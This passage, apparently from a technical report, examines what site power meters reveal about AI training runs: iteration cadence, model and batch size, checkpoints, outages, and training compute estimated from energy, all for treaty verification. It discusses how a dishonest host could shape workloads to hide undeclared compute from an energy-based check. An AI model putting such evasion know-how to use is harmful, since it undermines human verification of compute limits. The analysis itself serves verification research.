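Layers of a few milliseconds fall between those two cases. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025) provides the most relevant evidence. Data-center GPUs can exceed their rated power for about 50 milliseconds at a time, provided they stay within it over a full second. According to the paper, the rack's power supplies usually hide these peaks from the rest of the site, though this depends on the design. A supply that hides a 50-millisecond peak should also hide most of the variation between 3-millisecond layers.

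Kimpson and colleagues represent this filtering in some of their simulations with a standard low-pass filter, which weakens changes faster than a chosen cutoff. By the standard formula for this filter, the mildest version, with a cutoff of 8 Hz, passes nearly all of a 1 Hz swing but only about 0.07 percent of a 300 Hz pattern. The cutoff is an assumption, and their main simulations leave the filter out, so these figures show the size of the effect but not how any particular rack behaves.

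Unlike an agreed sampling limit, this filtering protects the host even if a verifier secretly samples faster than the treaty allows, because faster sampling would not recover detail that the power supplies had already reduced below the meter's noise. The protection applies only if the meter is on the grid side of the supplies. A board meter sits between the rack's power supply and the chip, so it measures the chip's power draw before most of this filtering occurs.

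### The swings that survive

A single card is a poor guide to how much a cluster's power varies. When Kimpson and colleagues trained a model on one A100, the card drew about 370 watts, and its power rose and fell by only about 0.4 percent with each iteration. A single card has no others to exchange gradients with, so it never enters the low-power communication phase. For a cluster, Kimpson and colleagues use Ko and Zhu's model, in which power falls by an average of 30 percent during that phase.

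The difference remains large when many cards are added together. A perfectly synchronized power ripple of 0.4 percent across 10,000 A100s would total about 15 kilowatts, while a 30 percent drop would total 1.1 megawatts. Putting more machines behind one meter therefore hides the layers but brings out an iteration cycle that is barely visible in the power of one card.

Choukse and colleagues at Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA published power readings from racks of H100 GPUs during a large training job. The energy of the fluctuations was concentrated between 0.2 and 3 Hz, which is far below the 300 Hz of the layer example and slow enough for a 10 Hz meter to record. Fainter, faster patterns could also be present.

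They report that these swings grow in proportion to the number of GPUs, as the formula predicts for synchronized boards, and can reach tens of megawatts in a single data center. However, they show a trace only for the racks, not for a whole site. Ko and Zhu cite grid-monitoring reports that link AI data centers to oscillations near 1 Hz, which suggests that the iteration cycle can pass through a site's electrical equipment to the grid.

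The clearest measurements of how power swings grow come from a much smaller system. In *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles*, Vercellino, Willard and colleagues (2026) recorded training jobs on up to 16 servers with four H100s each. They fine-tuned Llama-2 70B, a language model with 70 billion weights, and trained Stable Diffusion, an image generator. They added up the power of all the processors ten times a second, about as often as a rack meter would report.

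In both cases, the standard deviation of the total rose linearly with the number of servers. Going from 2 servers to 16 would multiply it by 8 at that rate, but by only 2.8 if the servers fluctuated independently. This fits the prediction for synchronized machines, but it is weak evidence about iterations in particular. The standard deviation covers the whole session, including about three minutes of start-up for the language model and regular pauses to evaluate both models. All the servers start and pause together, so these slow changes alone could produce the linear rise.

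The same recordings show that a slow, combined trace can reveal something about a model without revealing its layers. The two models' traces still looked clearly different after Vercellino and colleagues had added up the power of 64 GPUs. With 16 servers, the image generator's power varied between about 12 and 48 kilowatts. Evaluating it required generating images through many repeated steps, whereas a language model can sometimes be evaluated with a single forward pass. A verifier might therefore recognize the broad type of model from its evaluation periods. Two models are too few to show how fine a distinction is possible, especially since one was being fine-tuned and the other trained.

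These readings also came from sensors inside the servers. They show the effect of adding up many chips, but not the effect of the power supplies between the chips and a real rack meter.

### How large the swings are at a whole site

Many of the larger figures in this field are calculations. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) calculates a power swing of 66.7 megawatts for 100,000 H100s. It assumes that every GPU falls from its rated 700 watts to an idle level of about 100 watts at the same moment. Dividing the 600-watt difference by a power-supply efficiency of 0.9 gives 667 watts per GPU at the grid connection.

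Jensen and colleagues suggest that the power draw of a job with 50,000 GPUs might fall from 35 to 7 megawatts while the chips communicate, and they name Meta's Llama 3 as an example of a job that size. These figures illustrate scale and were not measured on Llama 3. The 35 megawatts is 50,000 times the 700-watt rating of an H100, and the 7 megawatts is what remains after an 80 percent drop.

The 80 percent drop is much deeper than the 30 percent drop in Ko and Zhu's model. Part of the difference may come from how well the software overlaps computing with communication. If chips keep computing while they exchange some of the gradients, their power falls less. Choukse and colleagues say that most training jobs still have a significant synchronization step at the end of each iteration, during which power can fall close to the idle level. On a 35-megawatt job, even a 30 percent drop would be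 10.5 megawatts, so a site meter should easily register either drop.

| Source | System | Power swing | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimpson and colleagues | One A100 | About 0.4 percent of 370 watts | Measured by the card's own sensors |
| Vercellino and colleagues | 64 H100s training an image generator | Between about 12 and 48 kilowatts | Measured by sensors inside the servers |
| Choukse and colleagues | Large training jobs | Tens of megawatts at one site | Stated without a site trace; the published trace covers H100 racks |
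| Ko and Zhu | A large training run | 30 percent drop on average | Model based on published measurements |
| Jensen and colleagues | 50,000 GPUs | From 35 to 7 megawatts | Illustrative calculation |
| *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* | 100,000 H100s | 66.7 megawatts | Calculation that assumes perfect synchronization |

A facility meter also registers cooling and other equipment that does not follow the training cycle. This makes the swing a smaller percentage of the total but does not reduce it in watts. If GPUs account for 60 percent of a site's power and their draw falls by 30 percent, the site's total falls by 18 percent. Steady overhead cannot obscure the cycle, because the verifier can subtract the average. Other computing jobs interfere more, since their power draw also varies. Kimpson and colleagues assume that one run accounts for 90 percent of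 the computing power behind the meter, which may be realistic for a site built for a single developer but not for one with many tenants.

### Architecture recovery at the site level

Neither these power studies nor the single-chip attacks tried to recover a model's architecture from a rack or facility meter. The argument that a model's layers can't be read from such a meter rests on the arithmetic of sampling and summing, and on what engineers know about power supplies. That argument is strong for a 10 Hz meter on a large site but weaker for a fast meter on a single rack, where the chips may run each layer in step.

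Direct evidence would require recording a multi-GPU training run with sensors on the chips and an external meter at the same time. Kimpson and colleagues plan to measure real multi-GPU training with an external meter but do not yet have the hardware. They say that claims about what reaches such a meter remain predictions until someone makes the simultaneous measurement. Outside researchers cannot easily use existing data instead, because operators treat power readings from large sites as proprietary.

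An attack on a slow meter might not need to read a model's layers, since Chaudhuri and colleagues' classifier could identify known models without doing so. When many copies serve different requests, most of the shape of each chip's trace would average out. In a synchronized training run, the chips would repeat the same slow pattern at the same time, so more of it would remain in the combined reading for a similar classifier to use. That classifier would still recognize only the models in its training data.

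## What a site's power trace shows about the training schedule

The power use of a synchronized training run follows a slow pattern that repeats with each iteration, high during computing and low during the exchange of gradients. In Ko and Zhu's model, the computing phase takes up 55 to 80 percent of each iteration.

Meta engineers have seen this cycle across a whole site. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a 150-megawatt data center with about 83,000 NVIDIA GB200 GPUs. The engineers report that when one job uses most of the GPUs, the drops on individual chips add up to large swings for the whole data center, and that these swings disappeared once they ran software that gives the chips dummy work during the drops. A site that already smooths its load this way would reveal little of what is described below.

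Engineers don't fully agree on the shape of the cycle. *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry* (2026), a study of the monitoring data that grid operators collect, describes a brief spike in power during the exchange instead of a drop. Either shape repeats once per iteration, so a meter could still detect how often iterations occur.

### Finding the cadence

Kimpson and colleagues tested whether a verifier could detect a training run from a site's power draw alone. In their simulated site, one main job shares the meter with four small training runs and four fine-tuning jobs, which adapt finished models to particular tasks. The main job is training in half of the traces and inference in the other half.

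For training, Kimpson and colleagues used Ko and Zhu's two-phase cycle, with a frequency between 0.5 and 1.5 Hz. They added a slow drift because an overheating GPU or a congested network link can slow the whole job for seconds to hours. Ko and Zhu offer no model of inference, so Kimpson and colleagues built one from random fluctuations spread between 0.1 and 4 Hz, with short pulses for prefill.

Their detector uses a method from sonar and gravitational-wave astronomy for following a frequency that wanders. It cuts a five-minute trace into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds each. In every frame, it measures how strongly the power fluctuates at 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 Hz, spaced 0.0625 Hz apart. The contrast of a frequency is the logarithm of its strength divided by the median strength in that frame. The detector then picks one frequency per frame to form the path with the highest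 score:

score = (sum of contrasts along the path − total steps between neighboring frequencies) ÷ number of frames

A training run produces one strong frequency that moves slowly, so a path can follow it without losing many points for changing frequency. Inference produces no such frequency, so the best path links random peaks. Kimpson and colleagues set the alarm threshold so that 1 percent of traces without a main training run would exceed it.

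When the host hid nothing, the detector found every training run whose cadence drifted by up to 0.4 Hz (one standard deviation). Its lowest rate was 96 percent, at a drift of 1.5 Hz, the largest tested. A simpler test that looks for a peak at one fixed frequency found 98 percent of steady runs, but only 59 percent of those that drifted by 0.1 Hz.

With a 1 percent false-alarm rate per five-minute window, a compliant site would set off about three false alarms a day, since a day has 288 windows. The verifier would have to wait for a repeated pattern before acting.

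All these rates come from simulated data. Nobody has checked the inference half of the model, on which the threshold depends, against real traces. The detector also responds to any persistent cycle in its range. Kimpson and colleagues list several sources other than training, including non-AI programs that repeat a loop, servers that do only prefill, and bulk inference on a large set of stored prompts. The A100's power-management oscillation is also in that range. A host that trains nothing could therefore trigger the detector and have to disclose more about its work to clear itself.

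If the host has declared a training run, the verifier learns nothing new from the alarm, but the path still leaks information because it records the cadence over time. The verifier could measure the average cadence accurately in a short time. If each iteration's length varies independently by 10 percent, the average over 300 iterations has an error of about 0.6 percent.

### From iteration time to model size

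The length of an iteration depends on how much arithmetic it contains. A model's *active parameters* are the weights it uses for each token. They can be far fewer than its total weights in a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parts. In the forward pass, each active parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token, or 2 FLOP. The backward pass takes about twice as much, for a total of 6 FLOP. Therefore

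compute rate × iteration time = 6 × active parameters × tokens per step

Tokens per step, or batch size, is the number of tokens the model processes before each weight update. The compute rate is the number of operations per second that all the chips together achieve, averaged over the whole iteration, including the exchange.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on its Llama 3 language models, gives figures for an example. Meta trained the largest model, which has 405 billion weights and uses all of them for every token, on up to 16,384 H100 GPUs. Each GPU achieved about 400 trillion operations a second, and each training step covered 16 million tokens.

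compute rate = 16,384 × 400 × 10^12 ≈ 6.55 × 10^18 FLOP per second

work per step = 6 × 405 × 10^9 × 16 × 10^6 ≈ 3.89 × 10^19 FLOP

iteration time = 3.89 × 10^19 ÷ 6.55 × 10^18 ≈ 5.9 seconds

Meta also lists a setup with 8,192 GPUs at 430 trillion operations a second each, for which the same calculation gives about 11 seconds.

A verifier would work backward, measuring the 5.9-second iteration time, taking the number of chips from the host's declaration, and estimating how efficiently they run. Multiplying the compute rate by the iteration time and dividing by 6 gives about 6.5 × 10^18, the product of active parameters and tokens per step. A model with 405 billion active parameters and 16 million tokens per step fits that figure, but so does one with 810 billion and 8 million, or one with 100 billion and 65 million. Power measurements alone cannot distinguish these models, but measurements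 of traffic between the machines might.

The efficiency estimate adds its own error. Llama 3's GPUs ran at about 41 percent of their peak speed. If the verifier assumed 50 percent, its figure for the product would be about 20 percent too high.

Still, some combinations of model size and batch size are more likely than others. Developers avoid very large batches because, as Kimpson and colleagues note, the model learns less from each token once the batch passes a critical size. Published scaling laws, which predict the best model size for a given amount of training compute, could narrow the range further. Under Meta's law, the best model size for its budget of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP was 402 billion weights. A verifier that had estimated the total compute from energy use could apply such a law to guess the model's size, then divide the product of model size and batch size by that guess to estimate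 the batch size.

The guess would have been almost exactly right for Llama 3, but it would often be wrong for other models. Meta found that a large model performs about as well when it is somewhat bigger or smaller than the recommended size, so a developer can choose another size for other reasons, such as cheaper inference. A scaling law fitted to models that use all their weights may also poorly predict the size of a mixture-of-experts model.

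### When the cadence is slower than expected

An iteration of 5.9 seconds repeats at about 0.17 Hz, well below the 0.5 to 1.5 Hz that Kimpson and colleagues assumed. They took that range from Ko and Zhu, who based it on the grid-monitoring reports. Other work allows for slower cycles. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* uses iterations of 1 to 10 seconds, and Choukse and colleagues report power swings with periods from a second or less to tens of seconds.

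The time each step takes also depends on how many chips share the work. At the same efficiency, 100,000 H100s would finish one of Llama 3's steps in about a second, which would put the run back in the assumed range.

The detector might still raise an alarm for the slower run, because a power cycle that switches sharply between two levels also contains *harmonics*, fluctuations at two, three or more times its main frequency. If power is high for 80 percent of each iteration, the second harmonic is about 80 percent as strong as the main frequency. For Llama 3, the second harmonic would be at 0.34 Hz, just inside the range that the detector searches. But a verifier that mistook it for the main frequency would conclude that iterations lasted 3 seconds, and would underestimate the product of model size and batch size by half.

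Searching at lower frequencies would avoid this mistake, but Kimpson and colleagues point out that it requires longer frames. A 16-second frame contains 16 cycles at 1 Hz but fewer than three of Llama 3's. A frame would have to last about 95 seconds to include 16 of those, and 36 overlapping frames would take about half an hour, which is a small delay for a run that lasts months. The published test therefore has a gap at slow cadences, but that gap would do little to protect a host.

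A slow cadence is harder to hide. A meter that averages over one second erases a 1 Hz cycle, but it retains about 95 percent of the amplitude at the main frequency of a 6-second cycle. A reading every two seconds would be enough to measure Llama 3's iteration time. Parties that chose a one-second meter to hide the cadence would therefore succeed for only some runs.

The trace may also contain several cycles at once. In a trace based on Choukse and colleagues' published readings, Jensen and colleagues found that the largest dips were about 22 seconds apart, although Choukse and colleagues found most of the energy in faster swings. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) describes training loads with a second, faster fluctuation of 5 to 30 Hz inside the high-power phase. If a verifier mistook a 22-second cycle for an iteration that actually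 lasted 2 seconds, its estimate would be 11 times too high. To identify the right cycle, the verifier would need to know something about the host's software.

### Changes in the cadence

A verifier that can't separate model size from batch size may still be able to detect a change in one of them. Meta increased Llama 3's batch size twice, from 4 million tokens to 8 million and then to 16 million. If it had used the same 16,384 GPUs at the same efficiency throughout, each iteration would have lengthened from about 1.5 seconds to 3 and then 6. The number of weights normally stays fixed during a run, so a verifier that saw the iteration time double while average power stayed the same could infer that the batch size had doubled, even if it knew neither size.

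The timing of these changes would also be visible. The second increase came after 2.87 trillion tokens, or about 12 days of training at full speed. The first came after 252 million tokens, or 63 iterations. That would take about a minute and a half, so the increase might be hard to distinguish from the irregular power draw when the job starts.

Near the end of pre-training, Meta lengthened the passages that Llama 3 trained on from 8,000 tokens to 128,000 in six stages. Longer passages require more arithmetic for attention, which the factor of 6 leaves out. With the batch still at 16 million tokens, the final iterations would take about 10 seconds each, by a standard estimate of that arithmetic. The cadence might therefore fall in steps over several days, but a verifier could easily confuse such a step with a modest increase in batch size.

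A verifier could also learn the number of weight updates by counting cycles. Llama 3's compute budget and batch sizes imply about 1.16 million updates. That is close to the 1.2 million steps over which Meta planned to lower the learning rate, which controls the size of each update. Meta published its batch sizes and learning-rate schedule, so a verifier would have learned little more about Llama 3 from a meter after publication. A rival could learn much more from the same readings about a developer that keeps such details private.

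If a run is split among several sites, each site's power draw rises and falls with the same training iterations, as *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry* explains. A verifier with a meter at each site could compare the traces to work out which sites were part of the same run.

### Starts, stops and pauses

Other events in a training schedule last longer than an iteration, so slower meters can detect them. Averaging makes a temporary drop in power look smaller:

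drop in the reading = real drop × (length of the drop ÷ averaging time)

If a site's readings vary by about 1 percent for unrelated reasons, such as cooling, a drop in power becomes hard to detect once averaging has reduced it to less than 1 percent of the site's total.

The start and end of a large run are the easiest to see. Meta reports that starting or stopping a whole job can change a data center's power by tens of megawatts almost at once. *A Phased Development Framework Enabling Islanded Operation of Sustainable AI Data Centers* (2026) adds that power can fall steeply after a run if no other job is waiting. If another job starts immediately, average power may barely change, and the verifier would have to look for a new cadence instead. At the speed in the example above, Llama 3's pre-training would take about 67 days without interruptions. Monthly readings would still show that a large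 job had run, but would date its start and end only to within a month. With daily readings, a rival could see when a run ended and might anticipate the release of a new model.

Large training runs are interrupted often. Meta counted 466 interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3, an average of one every 2.8 hours. It had planned 47 of them, and the other 419 were unexpected, mostly because of hardware faults. Meta still spent more than 90 percent of the time on useful training, so the average interruption took up at most 17 minutes. Part of that time probably went to repeating work done since the last saved copy, which would look like normal training on a meter. These figures are for interruptions to the job, so we can only infer how each one would look in the site's power. A rival with a meter that reported every minute could probably count most of them and estimate how reliable the host's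 cluster is.

Developers stop some training runs deliberately. *BootSeer* (2025), a study of how industrial training jobs start up, explains that teams working on the later stages of training end a job when a new approach doesn't improve results quickly. They may also lose their machines to a more important job. A trace with many short runs could therefore hint at how fast a developer is experimenting, though it would not show why any particular run ended.

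Training jobs also regularly save a *checkpoint*, a copy of the model's current state, so that they can resume after a failure. Meta lists waiting for checkpoints as one cause of sudden changes in its power use. For grid planning, *Privacy-Preserving Coordinated Operation of Power Grids and AI Data Centers* (2026) models a checkpoint as a short, deep drop in power followed by a steep recovery. Each GPU training Llama 3 saved at most 4 gigabytes, for a total of at most about 66 terabytes. At the storage system's peak speed of 7 terabytes a second, saving that much would pause training for about 9 seconds if training stopped for the whole write. The real pauses may have been much shorter, because Meta tries to minimize them and many GPUs had less to save.

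A 10-second checkpoint pause that halves the site's power would lower a one-minute reading by about 8 percent and an eight-minute reading by about 1 percent. A verifier could detect these dips more reliably by averaging over many checkpoints, provided they came at regular intervals. It would learn how often the host saves its work, which seems to be one of the less valuable details in a trace. Some sites may also fill the pauses with other work, as *Reshaping Checkpoint-Induced Power Variations Through Inference Workload Scheduling* (2026) proposes.

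The move from pre-training to reinforcement learning would probably interest a rival more. In reinforcement learning, the model generates answers, a scoring system grades them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The chips may therefore alternate between inference and training, and only training should produce a steady rhythm in the power trace. If one round of generating and training took ten minutes, a meter would need to report more often than every five minutes to follow it. But if some chips generate answers while others train, the alternation could disappear from the site's total power use.

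This is conjecture, since neither Ko and Zhu nor Kimpson and colleagues model reinforcement learning. Llama 3 is not a good test case either, because Meta tried reinforcement learning but relied mainly on other methods in six rounds of generating answers and fine-tuning.

The table gives the evidence for each event and the approximate reading interval at which the event would no longer be visible, assuming each reading is an average over the whole interval.

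| Event | Evidence | Interval at which it disappears |
|---|---|---|
| Iteration cycle | Measured on racks and reported for a whole site | Half an iteration: 0.5 seconds at 1 Hz, 3 seconds for Llama 3 |
| Start or end of a run | Reported by Meta from its own operations | About the length of the run; shorter intervals limit how precisely it can be dated |
| Outages and restarts | Interruptions counted by Meta; effect on site power inferred | One to two hours for separate outages at Llama 3's rate |
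| Checkpoints | Reported by Meta; size and timing modelled in grid studies | About 8 minutes for a 10-second pause that halves site power |
| Change of batch size | Change documented by Meta; effect on the trace calculated | 1.5 seconds to measure both the 3-second and the 6-second cycle |
| Longer training passages | Change documented by Meta; effect on the trace conjectured | About 3 seconds for Llama 3 |
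| Move to reinforcement learning | Conjectured | Half of one round of generating and training; a lasting change in average power could survive in daily readings |

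## Estimating training compute from energy

Averaging a power meter's readings over a long period, such as a month, hides iterations, checkpoints and outages but still shows how much energy the site used. A verifier can use that total to estimate training compute, the number of FLOP that went into a model.

Many rules use training compute as their threshold. A United States executive order, for example, temporarily required reports on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Under a treaty with such a limit, an estimate would be leakage if it were precise enough to show that a run used 40 percent of its allowance.

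### From joules to FLOP

The basic calculation is

training compute = energy ÷ energy per useful operation

where useful operations are the ones that the training algorithm requires. A site that draws an average of 100 megawatts for 90 days uses 100 × 10^6 watts × 7.78 × 10^6 seconds, or about 7.8 × 10^14 joules.

Only part of that energy reaches the accelerators. Operators measure a site's overhead by its power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is the site's total energy use divided by the energy use of its computing equipment. EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a report from an American electricity research institute, gives typical values below 1.3 for the largest operators' AI sites. At a PUE of 1.2, about 83 of the 100 megawatts would go to computing equipment, and the rest to cooling and power conversion.

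The computing equipment has overhead too. An H100 uses up to 700 watts. Adding its share of the server's processors, fans and networking brings this to 1,275 watts, and adding its share of the rest of the cluster brings it to about 1,500. These are maximums, and the same report cites an estimate that AI servers draw about 70 percent of their rated power on average.

It is simplest to combine all of this in one number, the all-in power per accelerator. At 1.4 kilowatts each, 100 megawatts would run about 71,000 H100s. Suppose each does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, as Meta's H100s did when they trained Llama 3. Then

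energy per useful operation = 1,400 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 3.5 × 10^−12 joules

training compute = 7.8 × 10^14 ÷ (3.5 × 10^−12) ≈ 2.2 × 10^26 FLOP

That is nearly six times the compute budget of the largest Llama 3 model.

Epoch AI, the research institute that prepared the EPRI report, did a similar calculation in reverse for xAI's Grok 4, estimating energy from compute. It started from an estimated 246 million hours of H100 time. It multiplied the chip's 700 watts by 2.03 for other hardware, by 1.2 for cooling and power conversion, and by 0.75 because average draw is below the peak. This gives 1.28 kilowatts per chip and about 310 gigawatt-hours in total.

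At 3.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation, 310 gigawatt-hours would correspond to 3.2 × 10^26 FLOP. Multiplying the chip-hours by 4 × 10^14 operations a second gives 3.5 × 10^26. The two figures are within about 10 percent of each other, but this only shows that 1.4 kilowatts per chip is a reasonable value, because Epoch AI calculated the energy from the chip-hours rather than measuring it. The chip-hours themselves rest largely on xAI's public statements, which Epoch AI describes as often vague.

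### How much the assumptions matter

The table changes one assumption of the worked example at a time.

| Assumption | Values tried | Estimated compute (10^26 FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 1.4 kilowatts and 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second per H100 | 2.2 |
| All-in power per accelerator | 1.7 to 1.05 kilowatts | 1.8 to 3.0 |
| Useful operations per second | 3.0 × 10^14 to 4.3 × 10^14 | 1.7 to 2.4 |
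| Number format | 8-bit, at twice the speed | 4.4 |
| Chip | NVIDIA's newer B200 | 3.6 |
| Share of the energy that went to the run | 50 to 90 percent | 1.1 to 2.0 |

The lower power figure is 70 percent of EPRI's 1,500 watts, and the higher one is Epoch AI's figure for Grok 4 without the reduction for average draw. The lowest useful rate is about 30 percent of the H100's peak in 16-bit arithmetic, which is the low end of what EPRI considers usual for large runs. The highest is the best rate that Meta reported for Llama 3.

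If the verifier knows that the host trained on H100s in 16-bit arithmetic, and that all the energy went to one run, the combined range is 1.4 to 3.2 × 10^26 FLOP, a factor of 2.3. If the verifier knows neither the chip nor the number format, the upper end rises to about 10^27 FLOP, more than seven times the lower end.

Number format is therefore one of the most important unknowns. Multiplying 8-bit numbers takes less energy than multiplying 16-bit ones, and on paper the switch to 8-bit doubles an H100's speed at the same power. EPRI doubts that developers get the full benefit in practice. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its database of AI data centers nevertheless assumes 8-bit arithmetic when rating a site's computing performance, because Epoch believes that most of the largest training runs now use it. A verifier that assumed 16-bit arithmetic could misestimate training compute by almost a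 factor of two.

The verifier could also use the calculation to find out the number format. If it knew the number of operations from another source, such as the host's declaration, it could divide the measured energy by that number. A result near 3.5 picojoules per operation would fit 16-bit training on H100s, while one near 1.8 would suggest 8-bit training. With a result in between, the verifier could find it hard to distinguish an efficient 16-bit run from an inefficient 8-bit one.

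Even a rough estimate may be enough to tell whether a run crossed a threshold. The low end of the H100 range is 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP, so the run in the example would exceed 10^26 FLOP if at least about three quarters of the site's energy went into it. A run that used a tenth as much energy would almost certainly fall below the threshold if the host used H100s or B200s. The estimate is least helpful for runs close to the threshold.

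### Calibrating the estimate

A verifier could replace many of these assumptions with measurements by running known workloads on the same hardware. An experimenter tried this in 2026 on a computer with two V100s, older NVIDIA data-center GPUs.

The experimenter wrote a script that trained small transformers, with 3 to 32 layers and widths from 512 to 2,048, on random tokens. Of 91 configurations, 88 kept both GPUs busy at least 80 percent of the time, and the experimenter made ten recordings of each of those. The GPUs' built-in sensors reported power twice a second. A counter in PyTorch calculated the true number of operations from the sizes of the matrices the program multiplied.

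The linear estimator subtracted the cards' idle power and an allowance for fixed overhead, then divided the remaining energy by the energy needed per trillion operations. The experimenter fitted the overhead and the energy per trillion operations on two thirds of the workloads and tested the estimator on the other third, repeating this with 200 random splits. The median error was 12.9 percent. Adding measurements of memory activity and of traffic between the two cards to the linear formula raised the error to 15.1 percent.

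A small neural network reduced the median error to 10.4 percent. It used the duration of each workload and the memory and traffic measurements as well as power, so this figure doesn't show how accurate estimates from a power meter alone could be. In an earlier test on a Jetson Orin Nano, a much smaller computer, the same experimenter got a mean error of 4.5 percent over 21 workloads.

These errors are far smaller than the range in the worked example because calibration removes most of the guesswork about hardware. But the test was easy in several ways. All the V100 workloads used 16-bit arithmetic, and the experimenter calibrated and tested on the same two cards. The sensors measured only the GPU boards, so the estimator did not have to allow for cooling, ordinary processors or other jobs. Estimates from a meter on a site with 71,000 accelerators may not be as accurate.

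### Why one energy total fits many amounts of work

In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) reach a much less encouraging result for verifiers. They measured how much energy an A100 uses for matrix multiplication across 60 combinations of number format, data values and memory use. The energy per operation ranged from 0.79 to 19.5 picojoules, so a joule could power as many as 1.3 trillion operations or as few as 51 billion.

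Most of this difference came from the number format, which changed energy use by a factor of 13.5 between 32-bit and 8-bit arithmetic. The data changed it by a factor of up to 1.88, because a chip uses energy when its transistors switch, and some values cause more switching than others. Energy use also rises with the square of the supply voltage. The researchers could not control the voltage on their system, so they assumed a factor of about 1.5 based on what engineers know about such chips.

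They then asked how much undeclared computing a host could hide within a given energy total by choosing its workload to mislead the verifier. They express the answer as a share of the chip's capacity, which is the work it could do at full speed in the declared number format over the same period. If the verifier can confirm the declared format but knows nothing else, the worst case is 1.16, so the energy total could not rule out undeclared work greater than the chip's entire capacity. The share can exceed 1 because undeclared work might use a faster format.

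This is an upper limit because it assumes that everything favors the host at once. The researchers reached 0.41 in tests on a second A100, so the problem is real even if the limit overstates it.

Under the strictest conditions, the limit falls to 0.059. The verifier must be able to re-run the declared work on similar hardware and know the clock speed of the host's chips. Kimpson and colleagues also assume that any undeclared work uses at least as much energy per operation as the less energy-intensive of two transformer workloads they measured, and that the chip's overhead stays within the range of a card already loaded with work. No verifier can yet observe the clock speed reliably from outside, and they say that without knowing it, re-running the work would leave the limit at about 1. They give no figure for a whole facility.

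The V100 result is consistent with this one because every V100 workload trained a transformer in the same number format on busy GPUs, so the energy per operation could not vary much. Kimpson and colleagues allow the host to vary it on purpose. A compliant host has no reason to do that. It chooses its number format to train a good model at a reasonable cost, its data comes from the training set, and it normally wants its chips to run efficiently.

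The V100 experiment is therefore the better guide to leakage, despite its small scale. The same meter could give a verifier a fairly good estimate of an honest host's compute but only weak evidence that a dishonest host did nothing else. So a host can't assume its compute is private just because researchers have found power meters unreliable for catching cheats.

Trying to make the count more reliable could also leak more information. The verifier would want to know the number format and clock speed, and to re-run samples of the work. If its own analysts received these details, they would learn about the host's training methods directly. Sampling power more often would help less, because the calculation by Kimpson and colleagues uses only the energy total. They do expect that a verifier with a good model of the hardware could learn somewhat more from a detailed power trace.

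### Many models fit the same compute

Suppose the verifier did know the training compute exactly. Over a whole run, the 6 FLOP per active parameter per token add up to

training compute = 6 × active parameters × training tokens

For the run in the worked example, the product of active parameters and training tokens is 3.7 × 10^25. This is consistent with a model with 400 billion active parameters trained on 93 trillion tokens, 1 trillion parameters on 37 trillion tokens, or 2 trillion parameters on about 19 trillion tokens. If the model is a mixture of experts, its total parameter count could be several times its active parameter count.

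Combining the energy total with the iteration time does not solve this. The iteration time gives the compute per step, and dividing the total by that gives only the number of steps, which the verifier could also find by counting cycles in the trace.

The energy may also have gone to more than one model. A developer could spend part of the 90 days on small experiments or on a run it later abandoned. In reinforcement learning, some of the energy goes to generating answers, which takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter per token, compared with 6 for training. An estimate for the site is therefore a better guide to how much computing the developer did than to the design of any one model.

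### What outsiders can already estimate

Some of this information is available without a meter. Epoch AI finds data centers through news reports, company announcements and satellite images, and then estimates the power capacity of their computing equipment, which it calls IT power. Much of the evidence is on the outside of the building. Nearly all the electricity that computers use turns into heat, so a site's cooling equipment indicates how much power it can use:

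IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

A cooling unit's capacity depends on its type, its size, and the number and diameter of its fans, which are visible in sharp satellite images. At a Google building in Omaha, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit document gave almost exactly the same figure.

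Product specifications suggest that such an estimate could be off by up to a factor of two in either direction. Where Epoch AI had other values to compare against, its results were 77 to 118 percent of those values, but it had adjusted the model partly to fit them. It expects 80 percent of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. Misidentifying the type of cooling can cause larger errors. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI mistook air-cooled equipment for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

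Researchers can check power estimates against permits and filings. In the United States, air-quality permits usually list the number and capacity of a site's backup generators, and grid operators sometimes announce large new connections. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, six separate estimates of total power ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts per building. For American sites that do not disclose their capacity, *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) estimates it from features including floor area and local climate.

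A rival can look up the results for the biggest sites. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks the Amazon site that Anthropic uses in New Carlisle, Indiana, first, with about 1,037 megawatts of IT power in November 2026, followed by xAI's Colossus 2 with about 946 and Abilene with about 824. The method also works on sites in China. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that a Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia has 170 megawatts of IT power and the computing performance of 81,000 H100s. That is about 2.1 kilowatts per H100 equivalent, compared with about 1.45 for an actual H100, so a verifier that assumed NVIDIA chips would overestimate the site's compute.

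A site's capacity does not show how heavily the host uses it, and outsiders have less evidence about use than about capacity. A utility knows how much power its customers draw, but a rival would need the utility's cooperation to get that data. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) adds that a utility can see a steady load of 10 megawatts but cannot tell from the load alone that it comes from an AI site, because many ordinary data centers and cryptocurrency mines draw as much. Sites with their own power plants may not appear in the utility's records.

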